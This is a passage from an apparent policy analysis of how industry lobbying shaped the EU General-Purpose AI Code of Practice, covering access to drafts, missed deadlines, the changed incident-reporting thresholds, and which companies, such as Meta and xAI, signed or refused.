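The imbalance seems to have grown towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. In a letter quoted by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the MEPs similarly alleged that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, although the Commission had not consulted Parliament on the changes. Other participants saw an overview on 3 July, a week before publication.

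Corporate Europe Observatory also looked at the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and the other two members of the consortium had commercial ties to large technology companies. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This could in principle have introduced bias, but the investigators did not show that it had. An academic they consulted said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

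Their most concrete finding is that Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved from the compulsory risks to the optional ones, and in March it was. The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated, but their requests may not have caused the change. The position paper by model providers made the same request "as suggested in the open questions raised by the Chairs" on the feedback form, so the chairs had apparently raised the possibility themselves before they received the companies' papers on that draft.

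### Signatures and the missed deadline

Companies also had leverage outside meetings, because the Commission wanted the leading developers to sign and a code without them would have looked like a failure. CCIA Europe (2024) warned in December that developers' adherence was "seriously at risk" without major improvements. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the final text was published. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that officials had made signatures "the currency of the Code’s success" and so given companies a reason to withhold them. They thought the Commission was underestimating its own position, since it could give the Code general validity without any signatures.

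As the deadline of 2 May approached and passed, the pressure extended from the Code to the Act itself:

- In late April, news broke that the US government's Mission to the EU had written to the Commission against the Code, as Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the Act.
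- On 30 June, 33 European startup founders and investors called the Code incomplete and warned that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form.
- On 3 July, the heads of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

The Commission refused to delay the Act. The Code appeared on 10 July, almost ten weeks late, and the duties took effect on 2 August as planned. Caroli and Uuk attributed the Code's delay partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. They also wrote that the drafters and the AI Office had spent the previous two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns as far as possible. Earlier, the third draft had come out nearly a month late, which contributed to the delay.

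On publication day, CCIA Europe cited "missed deadlines" when it asked for a longer compliance period. Its concern about time was reasonable, since a new signatory had about three weeks to prepare and the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on how the rules applied. But the delay was apparently due in part to work on meeting companies' objections.

### What this says about monitoring and incident reports

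The evidence on access shows that providers had more opportunity than anyone else to influence the drafters, and that the drafters had a reason to keep them content. It is much less informative about monitoring and incident reporting. Corporate Europe Observatory's examples of changed text concern the risk list and copyright. One of its sources, who worked on AI governance at a non-profit, said that the industry had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. Companies probably never spent most of their effort on incident reporting.

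The December draft included a duty to investigate "any suspicion" that a model was involved in a serious incident. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* asked the drafters to narrow this to "a reasonable suspicion". The drafters dropped the duty in March, and in July they made a "reasonable likelihood" the general threshold for reporting suspected involvement.

The July wording appears to match the companies' request closely, but the drafters could have arrived at it independently. Article 73, their acknowledged model, already uses the idea of a reasonable likelihood. The companies were also asking about when to investigate, whereas the July wording covers when to report. Their request may still have made the change easier to adopt.

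The incident commitment also became stricter at times when simple industry capture would have weakened it. Its first fixed deadlines appeared in March, when critics of lobbying saw the greatest dilution, and they remained in the July revision even though the twelve associations had complained about reporting burdens in between. Lobbying may still have prevented shorter deadlines or kept near misses out of the commitment. The workshop minutes, the texts that providers reportedly saw before publication and the AI Office's legal advice might show whether it did.

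### Who accepted the result

The Commission and the AI Board approved the Code in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Under Article 56, they assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Their approval therefore addresses the criticism that the Code fell short of the Act, but it does little to address the criticism that the Code went too far, because a text can cover every legal duty and still add others. Ebers's constitutional objection concerned a different step, an implementing act giving the Code general validity.

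Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early ones, but that the Act and the Code could still slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters (in a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) that the company wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry. Critics of the process had complained about that engagement.

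Meta maintained its refusal to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025). Article 55 still applies to any model with systemic risk that Meta places on the EU market, but the company has not accepted the Code's reporting deadlines. Meta was also the best-known American publisher of open-weight models at the time, so the Code's least settled provisions mattered more to it than to any other potential signatory.

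Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and so accepted all the monitoring and incident commitments, but it objected to the copyright rules. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) had called it unclear whether the Commission would let companies sign selectively. The option was useful for incident reporting because a company that disputed the rules on training data could still sign the safety chapter.

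The first year was lenient. In the same article, Gustavo Gil Gasiola quotes an informal assurance that the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they did not fully implement the Code straight away. Gil Gasiola adds that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

Political pressure on the Act continued in 2026. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported in May that negotiators had agreed to weaken and postpone parts of the Act, which critics saw as giving in to large technology companies. The amendments adopted in July did not change the incident duty in Article 55.

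Since enforcement began in August 2026, the early public disputes over serious incidents have involved OpenAI, which signed the Code. No case has yet tested how the AI Office would treat a late report from a company that never accepted the Code's deadlines. The Office's first two-yearly review is due by July 2027, counting from publication, and by then the Office should have close to a year of enforcement experience.
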